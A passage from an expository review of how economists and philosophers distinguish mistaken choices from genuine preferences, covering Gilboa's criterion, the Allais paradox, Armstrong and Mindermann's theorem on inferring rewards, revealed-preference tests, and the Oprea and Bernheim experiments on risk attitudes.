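Broome suggests two ways to limit such redescriptions. One is to treat outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other is to allow any distinction but apply his requirements of indifference, which forbid preferring one outcome to another without a good reason. Both would allow the guest's distinction, since she has a reason to leave the last apple for someone else. Neither would excuse a diner who prefers soup to salad when the menu is on white paper and salad to soup when it is on blue. Broome leaves open whether Maurice's fear of looking cowardly is a good enough reason.

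Broome concludes that a theory of rational choice cannot simply accept whatever ends people have. Without some judgment about which preferences are reasonable, the demand for consistency does not constrain choice.

The philosopher James Dreier gives the chooser a larger role. He would ask Maurice whether he cares that turning down mountaineering means staying at home. If Maurice hadn't noticed the circle, or doesn't care about the difference, his preferences are irrational. Mamou also thinks that the description should contain whatever matters to the chooser, but argues that decision theory takes this description as given. A separate theory would have to explain how people represent their options. Until such a theory exists, an observer can still ask whether a distinction affected the chooser before anyone pointed out the inconsistency.

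### Letting the chooser decide

Gilboa (2011), in *Problems in Decision Theory*, makes the chooser the final judge. He and David Schmeidler define behaviour as rational for a person if she does not wish to change it after someone explains the analysis of it to her without adding new facts. Suppose Bram has a 0.9 chance of a cheap year but keeps the low deductible because 500 is more than 250. If he wants to switch after hearing why he should weight each sum by its probability, his choice was irrational by his own standard. If he understands the argument and still doesn't want to switch, his choice was rational for him. If he switches only on learning that visits to his family doctor don't count, he made an error of information, which is not irrational under this definition.

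Gilboa's definition has a practical purpose. If people change their minds when they hear the theory, teaching it can improve their decisions by their own standards. If they don't, economists should revise the theory.

Slovic and Tversky had already carried out such a test in 1974, using a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In a common version, a person chooses twice between a safe option and a risky one. One of 100 numbered tickets, drawn at random, determines the prize in dollars:

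| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| First choice, risky | 0 | 5 million | 1 million |
| Second choice, safe | 1 million | 1 million | 0 |
| Second choice, risky | 0 | 5 million | 0 |

Many people take the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. This violates the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a person should ignore any ticket that pays the same under both options. The two choices are identical except for tickets 12 to 100. Allais thought the pattern reasonable, because only the first choice offers certain wealth, which a person may not want to give up. Savage chose this way when Allais gave him such problems in 1952, but later decided it was a mistake and changed his answer.

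Slovic and Tversky asked 29 people to make choices of this kind, gave each person an argument for the opposite position, and asked them to choose again. Violating the principle was still the most common pattern. By Gilboa's criterion, those who kept violating it were rational, while Savage's first answer was irrational for him. The choices were hypothetical and the group was small. Later experiments with real money have produced conflicting results.

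Gilboa's criterion also has an odd consequence, which he acknowledges. If two people choose as Savage first did, and only one understands the explanation and changes her mind, then by this standard she was irrational and the other person was rational. A gambler who still believes that heads is due after a clear lesson on coins would also count as rational. The result can depend on how good the teacher is, and on whether the person hears Savage's argument, Allais's or both.

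Gilboa and colleagues also offer a stricter standard, calling a decision objectively rational if one can convince any reasonable person that it is right. The gambler's bet fails this test. But someone must then decide who is reasonable, so the chooser is no longer the only judge.

*Irrational* proposes calling a decision irrational if it conflicts with a policy the person had already adopted. For example, someone who resolves to save for a holiday and then spends the money on a jacket would count as irrational. This definition uses the person's own standard, so it doesn't depend on a teacher. But the policy may have been a bad one, or the person may have had a good reason to abandon it.

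Gilboa's test requires a conversation, because a record of choices doesn't show whether the chooser would regret them after hearing the analysis. He notes that the test is therefore hard to apply to organisations, animals and computer programs.

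## Can behaviour alone reveal a mistake?

An observer who can't talk to the chooser may have only behaviour as evidence. Suppose an agent always picks A over B. It may like A and choose well, like B but always take the option it likes less, or have no preference and pick A out of habit. Watching it pick A another thousand times won't show which explanation is right, because it would pick A in all three cases.

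### Any behaviour fits any objective

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They divide an agent into two parts. The reward function R represents its objectives by giving every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p is the procedure, good or bad, that turns objectives into actions. Together they produce a policy π, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. An observer who knows π can accept any planner and reward function for which

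p(R) = π

The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner makes this equation true. The proof is that the equation holds for a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π.

More observation can't help, because the observer in the theorem already knows what the agent would do in every situation. This makes the problem worse than an older one, in which the observer knows that the agent chooses perfectly but several reward functions fit its behaviour. In that case, watching the agent in enough different environments identifies the reward function, apart from harmless differences of scale.

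Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs of planner and reward function, which anyone can construct mechanically from a policy:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the agent that always picks A |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the same behaviour whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | It wants nothing and acts by habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else | It wants to do exactly what it does |
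| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else | It hates what it does and always does what it hates most |

A fourth pair reverses a sensible account of the agent. It changes the sign of every reward and uses a planner that changes the signs back before it plans, so the behaviour stays the same. Under this pair, a mother who feeds her children well but occasionally forgets their lunch is described as wanting them to go hungry and almost always failing.

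Someone who wants to help the agent could therefore do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the harm by regret, which is how far a result falls short of the best possible under the agent's true reward function. They use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the helper does, some reward function makes the regret at least half the largest possible. For example, suppose a helper must give the agent either A or B. The one the agent likes is worth 1 and the other −1, so a wrong guess gives a regret of 2. A helper who tosses a coin has an average regret of 1 whichever the agent likes, and no other method guarantees a lower average. This guarantee is no better if the helper has already seen the agent pick A.

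### Why a simpler explanation isn't enough

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how complex an explanation is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

A program that produces a planner and a reward function can produce the policy with one more instruction, which runs the planner on the reward function. A few further instructions turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. If these added instructions take c bits in total, each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the simplest pair that fits. For instance, if the simplest pair takes 1,000,000 bits and c is 100, a degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,100 bits. The reversed pair is also within c bits of the original, since the program only has to add minus signs.

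The argument requires a programming language in which these instructions are short. One could design a language in which the correct pair is the single symbol "0" and every other pair is very long, but the designer would already need to know the correct pair. Researchers have no agreed definition of a reasonable language. The problem remains if we count a program's running time as well as its length, or if we require only the planner or only the rewards to be simple.

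These results show that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, but they leave open whether the correct pair is more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, though they present this as a conjecture. Their reason is that the correct pair must specify every human bias in detail, such as why anchoring seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that judgments about what is rational vary between cultures, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions.

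The conjecture could be false. If the brain contains something like goals and a flawed planner, the shortest program that reproduces human behaviour might contain them too. Small differences in length can also matter, because under a common version of Occam's razor each extra bit halves an explanation's initial probability. A pair of goals and planner that is 20 bits longer than another therefore starts out about a million times less likely. But nobody has shown that the correct pair is shorter than its rivals in a language chosen without knowing the answer, which this argument requires.

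The first theorem doesn't depend on the conjecture, but it allows planners that nobody would find plausible. People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they did not learn these assumptions from observation alone.

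Assumptions about the planner can restore a lot of information. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer watching an agent that is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the agent's average losses disappear over time, it can learn the agent's favourite action in each situation but, in general, not how the agent ranks the others. The observer can learn much more from an agent that is "noisily rational", meaning that the probability of each action rises exponentially with its value. If such an agent picks A over B 90% of the time, the gap in value between them is about five times as large as if it picked A 60% of the time. Programs that learn people's objectives often assume noisy rationality, although it implies that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, which is not true of every human bias.

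### Solving for beliefs and desires together

Even if an agent reasons perfectly, an observer has to work out both what it believes and what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand and loses only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice matches his bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has the tens. She reasons well in both cases, although the two objectives are exact opposites.

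Philosophers studied the general problem long before computer scientists did. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. In *Belief and the basis of meaning*, Davidson (1974) similarly argues that an interpreter has to settle a speaker's beliefs and meanings together. If someone says "it's raining" under a clear sky, they may have a false belief or may mean something else by the words.

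Both philosophers relied on a principle of charity. For Davidson, an interpreter must assume that a speaker is largely rational and that most of the speaker's beliefs are true. Lewis's version attributes to Karl the beliefs and desires that we would have in his place, and a separate principle requires his actions to serve those desires. Charity rules out the interpretation that an agent hates everything it does. But it assumes that mistakes are exceptions, so its results can't be used as evidence that people are mostly rational. It may also allow more than one interpretation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes the stronger view that there is never a single correct way to determine what someone means and believes.

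Economists face the same difficulty when they try to measure patience. Suppose a student studies every evening, and each evening brings her a benefit worth 20 next year. She may dislike studying, valuing it at −10 tonight, but count next year's benefits at 90% of their value. The evening is then worth −10 + 0.9 × 20 = 8 to her. Or she may enjoy studying, valuing it at 4 tonight, and count next year's benefits at only 20% of their value. The evening is then worth 4 + 0.2 × 20 = 8. In both cases she will give up studying only for something worth more than 8.

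The economist John Rust showed in 1994 that this problem is general: whatever discount rate the observer assumes, some set of immediate payoffs explains the same choices. In 2002, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar worked out which extra assumptions would solve it. One is that something changes the later payoff but not the immediate one. If next year's benefit doubles to 40, an evening of studying becomes worth 26 to the patient student and 12 to the impatient one, so they will now turn down different invitations. The observer still has to assume that the larger benefit doesn't make studying itself more enjoyable.

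### What consistency tests can show

Economists can test whether choices fit any stable objective at all without first deciding what it is. Suppose a shopper buys only apples and pears, and spends 10 euros a week:

| | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | What she buys | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 1 euro | 2 euros | 2 apples, 4 pears | 8 euros |
| Week 2 | 2 euros | 1 euro | 4 apples, 2 pears | 8 euros |

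In week 1 she bought the first basket when she could have bought the second and had 2 euros left for more fruit, so she seems to prefer the first. In week 2 she bought the second when she could have bought the first and had 2 euros left, which suggests the opposite preference. No fixed ranking in which more fruit is better can explain both choices.

She has violated the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP. A basket is revealed preferred to another if the shopper bought it when she could have afforded the other, or if a chain of such choices connects them. Under GARP, if basket x is revealed preferred to basket y, x must not have been cheaper than y when she bought y. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, explains the economist Sydney Afriat's theorem that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if the shopper could have been maximising some continuous utility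 function that rises with the amount of each good. Usually many such functions fit the purchases.

Afriat also proposed a score for how serious the violations are. It is the largest fraction of each budget that an observer can count as available without finding a contradiction. The fruit shopper scores 0.8, because her purchases stop contradicting each other once the observer counts less than 8 of her 10 euros as available.

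A violation does not prove a mistake, since the shopper may have had guests in week 1 who loved pears. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) points out that an observer can describe a violation either as a change in preferences or as wasted money. The observer sees only prices and quantities, which are the same under both descriptions.

Passing the test proves even less about whether someone chose well. A shopper who always spends half her money on apples and half on pears will satisfy GARP at any prices, even if she has never considered which she would rather eat. So will one who buys mostly pears because she wrongly believes apples make her ill. Andrews notes more generally that someone can act consistently on terrible beliefs and objectives.

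Some researchers have treated consistency scores as a measure of how good a person is at making decisions. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They calculated one score from each customer's purchases of meat and vegetables over 24 months, and another from 22 decisions in which the customer divided tokens between two accounts, knowing that only one of them, picked at random, would pay out. The average scores were almost the same, at 0.946 in the supermarket and 0.941 in the experiment, but customers' scores in the two settings were uncorrelated.

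In a second experiment with 302 other customers, scores were correlated across tasks about risk, sharing money and buying food, with coefficients between 0.25 and 0.41. Scores in experiments may therefore partly reflect a common skill. Chen and colleagues found that consistency in the supermarket also varied with the season, the time of day and discounts. Some apparently poor decisions there could be responses to circumstances missing from the purchase records.

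### One careless person or several tastes

Inconsistent choices may come from random slips, or from someone who wants different things on different occasions. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, proposes a way to tell these apart when the observer can't see which occasion is which. The method chooses the number of preference rankings, k, that minimises

k + λε

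where ε is the number of choices that none of the k rankings explains, and λ sets how costly an unexplained choice is compared with an extra ranking. Suppose one ranking explains 55 of a customer's 100 café orders, a second explains another 40, and a third explains 3 more. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 5.5, 2.5 and 3.2. The observer should conclude that the customer has two preferences, perhaps one for workdays and one for weekends, and made five errors.

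Liang proves that, for suitable values of λ, this method very probably finds the right number of preferences if there is enough data, errors are rare, and the preferences are few and lead to clearly different choices. The last condition can fail even without errors. Suppose someone sometimes ranks three drinks as coffee, tea, juice, sometimes as coffee, juice, tea, and sometimes as juice, tea, coffee. Every choice she makes using the second ranking also fits the first or the third, so we can't detect the second from her choices, however many we record.

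The method also works for groups. In a study of milk purchases by 500 Danish households, it took five preferences to explain every household's choices, but the fifth accounted for only eight households, and Liang treats it as noise. However, the method can detect errors only because they are rare and irregular. If the café customer often orders whatever is at the top of the menu, that habit may look like a second preference.

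Pooling different people's choices can create the opposite illusion, making ordinary differences in taste look like difficulty in choosing. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) describes an experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. For a single typical person, the last figure should be at least 84%, because the value gap between KitKat and fruit snacks should be the largest of the three. From the 61% figure, an observer might conclude that people find chocolate and fruit hard to compare and often choose wrongly.

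But the percentages also fit a population in which nobody ever makes a mistake:

| Share of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks |
| 23% | Fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's |

Si found that differences between people explained the results of this experiment and another one well, without assuming that people had difficulty comparing the options. But such differences can't explain every pattern. Suppose 90% of people chose A over B and 90% chose B over C. If everyone had a fixed ranking, at least 80% would have to choose A over C. If only 60% did, that would be evidence that A and C are hard to compare.

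### When nobody sees the other option's result

Knowing how choices turned out may not help either, if the observer never sees what would have happened otherwise. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, considers a government that makes a series of decisions while an opposition recommends alternatives. One side has all the other's information and more. The public sees the opposition's recommendations, but only the results of what the government did. If both sides choose what they think best, the public can't tell whether following the opposition would have gone better.

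The public can do better if both sides care only about winning its approval and it announces in advance how it will score them. Babichenko proves that some scoring rule will identify the better-informed side in the long run if both choose at the same time. If one side can respond to the other's choice, no such rule works in general. Even when a rule works, a government trying to score well may not do what is best for the public. With two options, no rule that identifies the better-informed side can secure more than half of the best achievable welfare, which is the share that choosing at random would secure.

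### Modest assumptions that expose mistakes

Köszegi and Rabin (2008) argue in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* that economists have always needed untestable assumptions to infer preferences from choices. For example, a woman who always chooses cake over a painful death might still prefer the death when someone else decides which she gets. Nobody can test this by offering her the choice, because then she would be the one deciding. We dismiss the idea because it is absurd, although her behaviour is compatible with it.

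Köszegi and Rabin therefore suggest replacing the assumption that people never make mistakes with weaker assumptions under which behaviour can reveal mistakes. For example, suppose a fair coin has just landed heads six times, and a woman can bet on the next toss. A correct bet on heads gives her a 55% chance of winning a dollar, and a correct bet on tails gives her a 45% chance. Her overall chance of winning is therefore 27.5% if she bets on heads and 22.5% if she bets on tails. If she bets on tails, and we assume that she likes to win and values a dollar equally however the coin lands, she must believe that tails has a probability above 55%, which is false for a fair coin.

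If someone bets on tails after a run of heads, and on heads after a run of tails, her choices could be explained by her enjoying such bets. Köszegi and Rabin call such preferences "wacky" and prefer to conclude that she believes in the gambler's fallacy, the idea that tails is due after many heads. This explanation also helps to identify what she wants. Suppose that after six heads she asks for blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, and after six tails she asks for the reverse. If she believes in the fallacy, she has arranged each time to get blueberries in the case she thinks more likely, so she probably likes them more. If she merely enjoyed betting on a change, we couldn't infer from these choices which berry she prefers.

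The same method could help explain why small investors trade so often that fees consume much of their returns. They may enjoy trading, or wrongly expect the shares they buy to outperform others. If they also bet that these shares will do better, false beliefs become the more likely explanation. But a bet is harder to interpret when the person already has money riding on the outcome. Suppose an investor thinks the market has a 57% chance of rising, but values a dollar twice as much if it falls because she will then be poorer. She will pay only about 40 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the market rises, as if she thought the chance were 40%.

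Sometimes behaviour reveals a mistake without revealing which choice was wrong. Köszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetic, and would commit to that in advance if she could. During labour she asks for the anaesthetic. Her later choice is the better one if she had underestimated the pain, but her earlier choice is better if she wanted all along to manage without anaesthetic and lacked the self-control. A planner who wanted to help her would need to know which explanation is true.

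Other evidence can help to decide between explanations that fit the same choices, though each kind needs an assumption of its own:

| Evidence | What it can help separate | What the observer must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on an event | False beliefs from unusual tastes | The person values money equally whatever happens |
| Choices made when a particular error is unlikely, such as a hungry person choosing a meal to eat at once | Real preferences from poor predictions of them | The observer knows when the error is unlikely |
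| A change in later payoffs only | Patience from enjoyment of the activity | The immediate payoff stays the same |
| Many choices by the same person | Errors from differences between people | The person's tastes and circumstances stay the same |
| The process behind a choice, such as a program's code or a person's brain activity | Opposite motives for the same act, as with Alice | The observer knows what the parts of the process represent |
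| What people say about their beliefs and reasons | False beliefs from deliberate choices | People know their own reasons and report them honestly |

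## Which experiments can tell mistakes from preferences?

Experimenters set the options, the odds and the payments, so they can rule out many of the hidden circumstances that confuse an observer of everyday choices. If a problem has a right answer, as in the Nairobi experiment, they can also check whether people got it right. Choices about risk usually have no right answer, so economists have had to find other ways to tell whether an odd choice is a mistake or what the person wants.

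### Two puzzling habits

Suppose a participant can take 23 dollars for certain or draw a ticket from a bag in which 80% of the tickets pay 30 dollars and the rest pay nothing. A ticket pays 24 dollars on average. Bernheim and colleagues studied such choices in a series of experiments with more than 4,000 participants and 74,000 decisions. The certain amount was a dollar less than the average ticket payment in half of the tasks and a dollar more in the other half. Someone who cared only about the average would take the certain amount half the time.

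In the main experiment, participants took it 74% of the time. Even if they always took it when it was worth more than the bag, they must have taken it in nearly half of the cases where it was worth a dollar less. Economists call this small-stakes risk aversion. The sums are too small for wealth to explain this aversion, as with the bank clients who refused a favorable coin flip.

The experiments also included versions of each task with every chance of winning cut to a fifth. The participant then chose between a 20% chance of 23 dollars and a 16% chance of 30 dollars. This is like adding a preliminary draw that ends the game with nothing 80% of the time and otherwise leads to the original choice. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, a person who maximises expected utility prefers the 23 dollars in the original task when

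u(23) > 0.8 × u(30)

and in the new task when

0.2 × u(23) > 0.16 × u(30)

The condition for preferring the safer option is the same in both choices, so nobody who maximises expected utility should switch. But participants chose the safer option 15 percentage points less often when the chances of winning were lower, a pattern called the common ratio effect. Switching may be a mistake, or people may value certainty for its own sake, as Allais thought.

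### Asking people to revise

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether people would correct such inconsistencies themselves. Their test resembles Gilboa's criterion, under which a choice is irrational if the chooser wants to change it after seeing an analysis. But they also paid people for their decisions and began by asking participants which principles they wanted to follow.

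The 110 participants, mostly university students, first looked at diagrams of six rules from decision theory. One rule is that someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A when C is not on offer. For each rule, participants could have it applied to a later choice or make that choice themselves. About 85% chose to have the rule applied. They might have done so to please the experimenters or to save effort, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as picking B when C is not on offer after the participant has picked A from all three. Only about 10% chose these.

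Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries that tend to make people break the rules. For example, a participant might choose a 20% chance of $10 over a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7, but might switch to the $6 lottery once the $7 lottery was removed. People who had asked for a rule broke it as often as people who had not.

Finally, participants saw each conflict on one screen and could change their lottery choices, give up the rule or leave both as they were. In 47% of 468 conflicts they changed their lottery choices to fit the rule, and in 13% they gave up the rule. With the opposite rules, they changed their choices in 20% of conflicts and gave up the rule in 35%, so they were not just obeying whatever rule was on the screen.

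The method works less well for the common ratio effect, which is a violation of the independence rule. Under that rule, someone who prefers one lottery to another should still prefer it when both are mixed in the same way with a third. Participants changed their choices to fit independence in only 34% of conflicts, compared with 78% for the rule about A, B and C. In an online experiment, 500 other people made their choices fit independence in 31% of conflicts, and its opposite just as often.

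People who did better on a set of problems like the bat-and-ball question were about as likely to abandon independence as to follow it, while those who did worse followed it more often than they abandoned it. Stanovich and West took the views of more able people as a clue to the right norm, and by that reasoning this result counts slightly against independence.

Revising a choice doesn't always mean the original was wrong. One participant said the choices that broke a rule had been the hardest to make, and switched them all to what the rule would pick. Someone who finds two lotteries almost equally attractive may use a rule to break the tie. Refusing to revise a choice doesn't show that it was deliberate, either. Participants left 37% of conflicts unresolved, perhaps because they were tired or didn't follow the explanation.

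### Taking the risk away

If a habit comes from a taste for or against risk, it should disappear when there is no risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested this by asking people how much they would pay for sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held 25 dollars each and ten were empty. In the lottery version, the buyer received the contents of one random box. In the "deterministic mirror" version, the buyer received the average of all 100 boxes, which is 22.50 dollars for certain. A person can reasonably value the lottery at less than 22.50 dollars, but valuing the mirror at less is a mistake.

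With lotteries, participants behaved as people had in many earlier studies. They valued likely gains at less than the average payment and unlikely gains at more. They took risks to avoid likely losses and were cautious about unlikely ones. This fourfold pattern is one of the main supports for prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In that theory, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones, and they mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain.

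People behaved nearly the same way with mirrors as with lotteries. Among the 184 participants in the main experiment, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong with mirrors, and the extra weight on losses was about 80% as strong. A mirror in which half the boxes add 16 dollars and half take away 10 pays 3 dollars for certain, but people tended to treat such mirrors as if they could lose money on them.

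People who showed the pattern in one task also tended to show it in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% showed it with lotteries but not with mirrors. Oprea concludes that people find lotteries hard to value and use rough shortcuts, as they do for mirrors. Making the arithmetic easier by using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference. But when students did the task for five times the money, the fourfold pattern was 82% as strong with mirrors as with lotteries, and the extra weight on losses was only 54% as strong.

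Everyone agrees that misvaluing a mirror is a mistake. But drawing a conclusion about lotteries from this mistake requires assuming that poor reasoning causes both kinds of behaviour. A participant who doesn't notice that the payment rule has changed will also value a mirror like a lottery. Her values for mirrors then reflect her attitude to risk, without showing that this attitude is a mistake.

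### Confusion or complexity?

Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu argued in 2025 that such confusion explains Oprea's result. They pointed out that 75% of his participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median participant valued mirrors at or very close to the amount the mirrors paid, and valued lotteries largely as prospect theory predicts. Mistakes about mirrors therefore can't explain how such a person values lotteries.

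Careless answers can also look like the fourfold pattern, as the research blog Data Colada explains. Someone who names random amounts between 0 and 25 dollars will average 12.50 dollars for every set of boxes, which is too much for a mirror with ten full boxes, which pays 2.50 dollars, and too little for one with 90, which pays 22.50 dollars.

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu*, Oprea (2025) objected to the use of medians. Even among participants who made no errors on the questions, the mean values for mirrors differed from the correct values in the direction prospect theory predicts for lotteries. About three quarters of the individual valuation errors also went in that direction, and the correlation between behaviour with mirrors and behaviour with lotteries remained about as strong.

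He also argued that the questions were meant to teach participants, who received corrections and could try as often as they liked. The error rate fell by more than half from the first relevant mirror question to the last. Three questions could reveal whether a participant mistook a mirror for a lottery, and only 10% of participants gave answers consistent with that mistake on all three.

Simonsohn (2025), in *“Complexity” 2*, replied that a few extreme answers can distort a mean. If one person pays 1,000 dollars for a mirror and everyone else values it correctly, the mean is wrong even though nearly all participants are right. He would rather count how many people show the pattern.

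Both sides can be right about these figures, because most careful participants may have understood the mirrors while those who got them wrong mostly erred in the same direction. The correlation is better evidence of a common cause, but carelessness could also produce it, since people who answer carelessly in one task are likely to do so in the other.

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that riskless tasks can produce these patterns, but thinks this supports prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky based their theory on general features of perception, such as how people judge temperature relative to what they are used to. They never limited these features to risk, and they wrote that the resulting choices must have "normatively unacceptable consequences".

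Wakker traces part of the dispute to the word "preference". Oprea uses it to mean the ranking that should count when judging a person's welfare, while economists commonly use it to mean whatever a person chooses. Prospect theory can therefore describe choices accurately even if those choices are mistakes. Wakker and others have used the theory to estimate how far someone's choices distort probabilities and then remove the distortion, to get closer to what the person really wants.

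### Three methods applied to the same choices

Bernheim and colleagues compared three ways of identifying improvable choices in an experiment with 999 participants. Each participant made 20 choices, some between lotteries and some between riskless versions of them. In the riskless version of the earlier example, the bag paid 0.8 × 30 dollars whichever ticket came out, so a participant only had to work out that this is 24 dollars and compare it with the other sum.

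To check comprehension, participants filled in a table for each option with the chance of drawing each colour of ticket and the amount it paid. Two thirds of them did this before each choice, and the others did it after making all their choices. Everyone also rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. The three methods gave conflicting results:

| Method | How often people took the certain amount | Common ratio effect | What the method implies |
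|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 75% with a correct table, 67% with an incorrect one | 15 points with correct tables, 8 with incorrect ones | Misunderstanding does not explain the two habits |
| Confidence | 78% with ratings of 50 or more, 43% with lower ratings | 19 points with higher ratings, −15 with lower ones | People who lack the habits are making mistakes |
| Matching riskless tasks | 76% with lotteries, 64% for the equivalent option without risk | 17 points with lotteries, 14 without risk | The habits are mistakes |

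The comprehension figures come from people who filled in the tables first, and the other figures come from people who filled them in afterwards. The first group got only 11% of the lottery tables wrong, and both habits were stronger when the tables were right, so it is hard to blame the habits on misreading the tickets or prizes.

But people can understand a task and still choose badly. The riskless tasks can measure how often this happens, because one option always paid more. Of every 1,000 riskless choices by people who filled in the tables first, about 106 were for the smaller sum. People had filled in the table wrongly in 79 of these cases and correctly in the other 27, so checking comprehension missed about a quarter of the mistakes. It would probably miss more with lotteries, where mistakes are easier to make. In the notation of X, F and u, the tables test whether a person has understood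 the options and their consequences, but not whether she then picks the best one.

Some people who picked the smaller amount may have distrusted their own arithmetic, and avoiding a calculation they might have got wrong can look like avoiding risk. In a later experiment, Bernheim and colleagues varied which option required a calculation. When the second option paid more, participants chose it 93% of the time if only the first required a calculation, but 84% of the time if only the second did.

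### When people know there is no risk

Filling in the tables first made the match between risky and riskless choices much weaker. The two habits stayed about as strong with lotteries, but in the riskless tasks, participants took the equivalent of the certain amount only 55% of the time, and the gap that resembled the common ratio effect shrank to 6 points.

The tables also showed when participants had mistaken a certain sum for a gamble. In 12% of riskless tasks, they wrote that different tickets would pay different amounts. In those tasks, they chose the equivalent of the certain amount 71% of the time and the gap was 23 points, compared with 53% and 4 points in the other riskless tasks.

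Bernheim and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,200 people. Like Oprea's, it used the same display for risky and riskless tasks and included similar comprehension questions. When participants saw an on-screen reminder that a task involved no risk, the corresponding figures were 53% and 2 points. Participants still chose the smaller sum 27% of the time, but their errors no longer resembled an aversion to risk. George Wu, one of Oprea's critics, found something similar in a separate experiment.

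Oprea suggested that people who got the comprehension questions wrong were making little effort and used the same shortcuts in both the lottery and riskless tasks. If so, they should show stronger habits than other participants with real lotteries. Their habits were slightly weaker in Bernheim and colleagues' experiments, although Oprea found them somewhat stronger in his own data. In the main experiment, errors on the comprehension questions predicted later confusion about the riskless tasks, even though participants had received corrections.

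This weakens the case for treating the two habits as mistakes based on riskless tasks alone. An experimenter who uses such tasks has to show that participants knew the risk was gone and still followed the same pattern. Even then, participants may have applied their usual attitude to risk to avoid a calculation. That would be a mistake in the riskless task, but it would not make the same attitude wrong for a real lottery.

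### What does low confidence mean?

Someone who takes the bag instead of 23 dollars may be sure she chose well but unsure she will win. If she gives a low confidence rating, an observer could wrongly conclude that she doubts her decision.

Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 other participants to rate eight possible reasons for being less than fully confident in a choice. Half of the reasons implied that the person might have been able to choose better, for example because they had misunderstood the options or used an unreliable shortcut. Participants gave their top rating to a reason of this kind in only 22% of cases for lotteries, but in 52% for riskless tasks. In half of the lottery cases, they gave it to the reason that they couldn't know what their chosen option would pay. The same confidence rating can therefore mean different things in different tasks.

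Enke and Graeber (2026) offer another interpretation in *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”*. In earlier work they had asked people how certain they were that they had made their best decision, given their preferences and the available information. They argue that not knowing what a lottery will pay can itself make it hard for people to decide whether they want it. They repeated the survey with 206 people and added a question about this reason. When participants gave this reason the top rating, 74% of the time they said that not knowing the payment made them unsure which option they preferred. In the remaining cases they meant only that they didn't know how much money they would get.

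The added question asked people to explain themselves afterwards, so the answers are weak evidence on their own. Enke and Graeber also analysed 948 choices between a lottery and a guaranteed sum, each of which participants had made five times in a row. The more a lottery's possible payments varied, the more participants switched between the options (a correlation of 0.53). This supports the idea that risk makes decisions harder, and it doesn't rely on people's accounts of their own thinking.

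Bernheim and colleagues report a comparison that fits their own interpretation better. About 50% of people who chose a lottery over a certain amount were less than fully confident mainly because they didn't know what they would receive, compared with about 26% of those who took the certain amount. If the risk had merely made the decision difficult, it should have troubled both groups more equally. But more of the people who took the certain amount may have found the decision easy, so the comparison doesn't rule out either interpretation.

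The two sides disagree less about how to use confidence ratings. Enke and Graeber write that they never meant low confidence to be a general test for mistakes, though they acknowledge that their earlier papers were sometimes imprecise about this. In some tasks with right answers, confident people are often wrong while doubtful people are right. They also point out that economists don't agree on whether small-stakes risk aversion and the common ratio effect are mistakes, so the link between these patterns and confidence can't show how well confidence detects mistakes.

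### Uncertainty about one's own preferences

Enke and Graeber suggest that people with such habits may be responding sensibly to imperfect information about what they want, rather than making mistakes or acting on unusual preferences.

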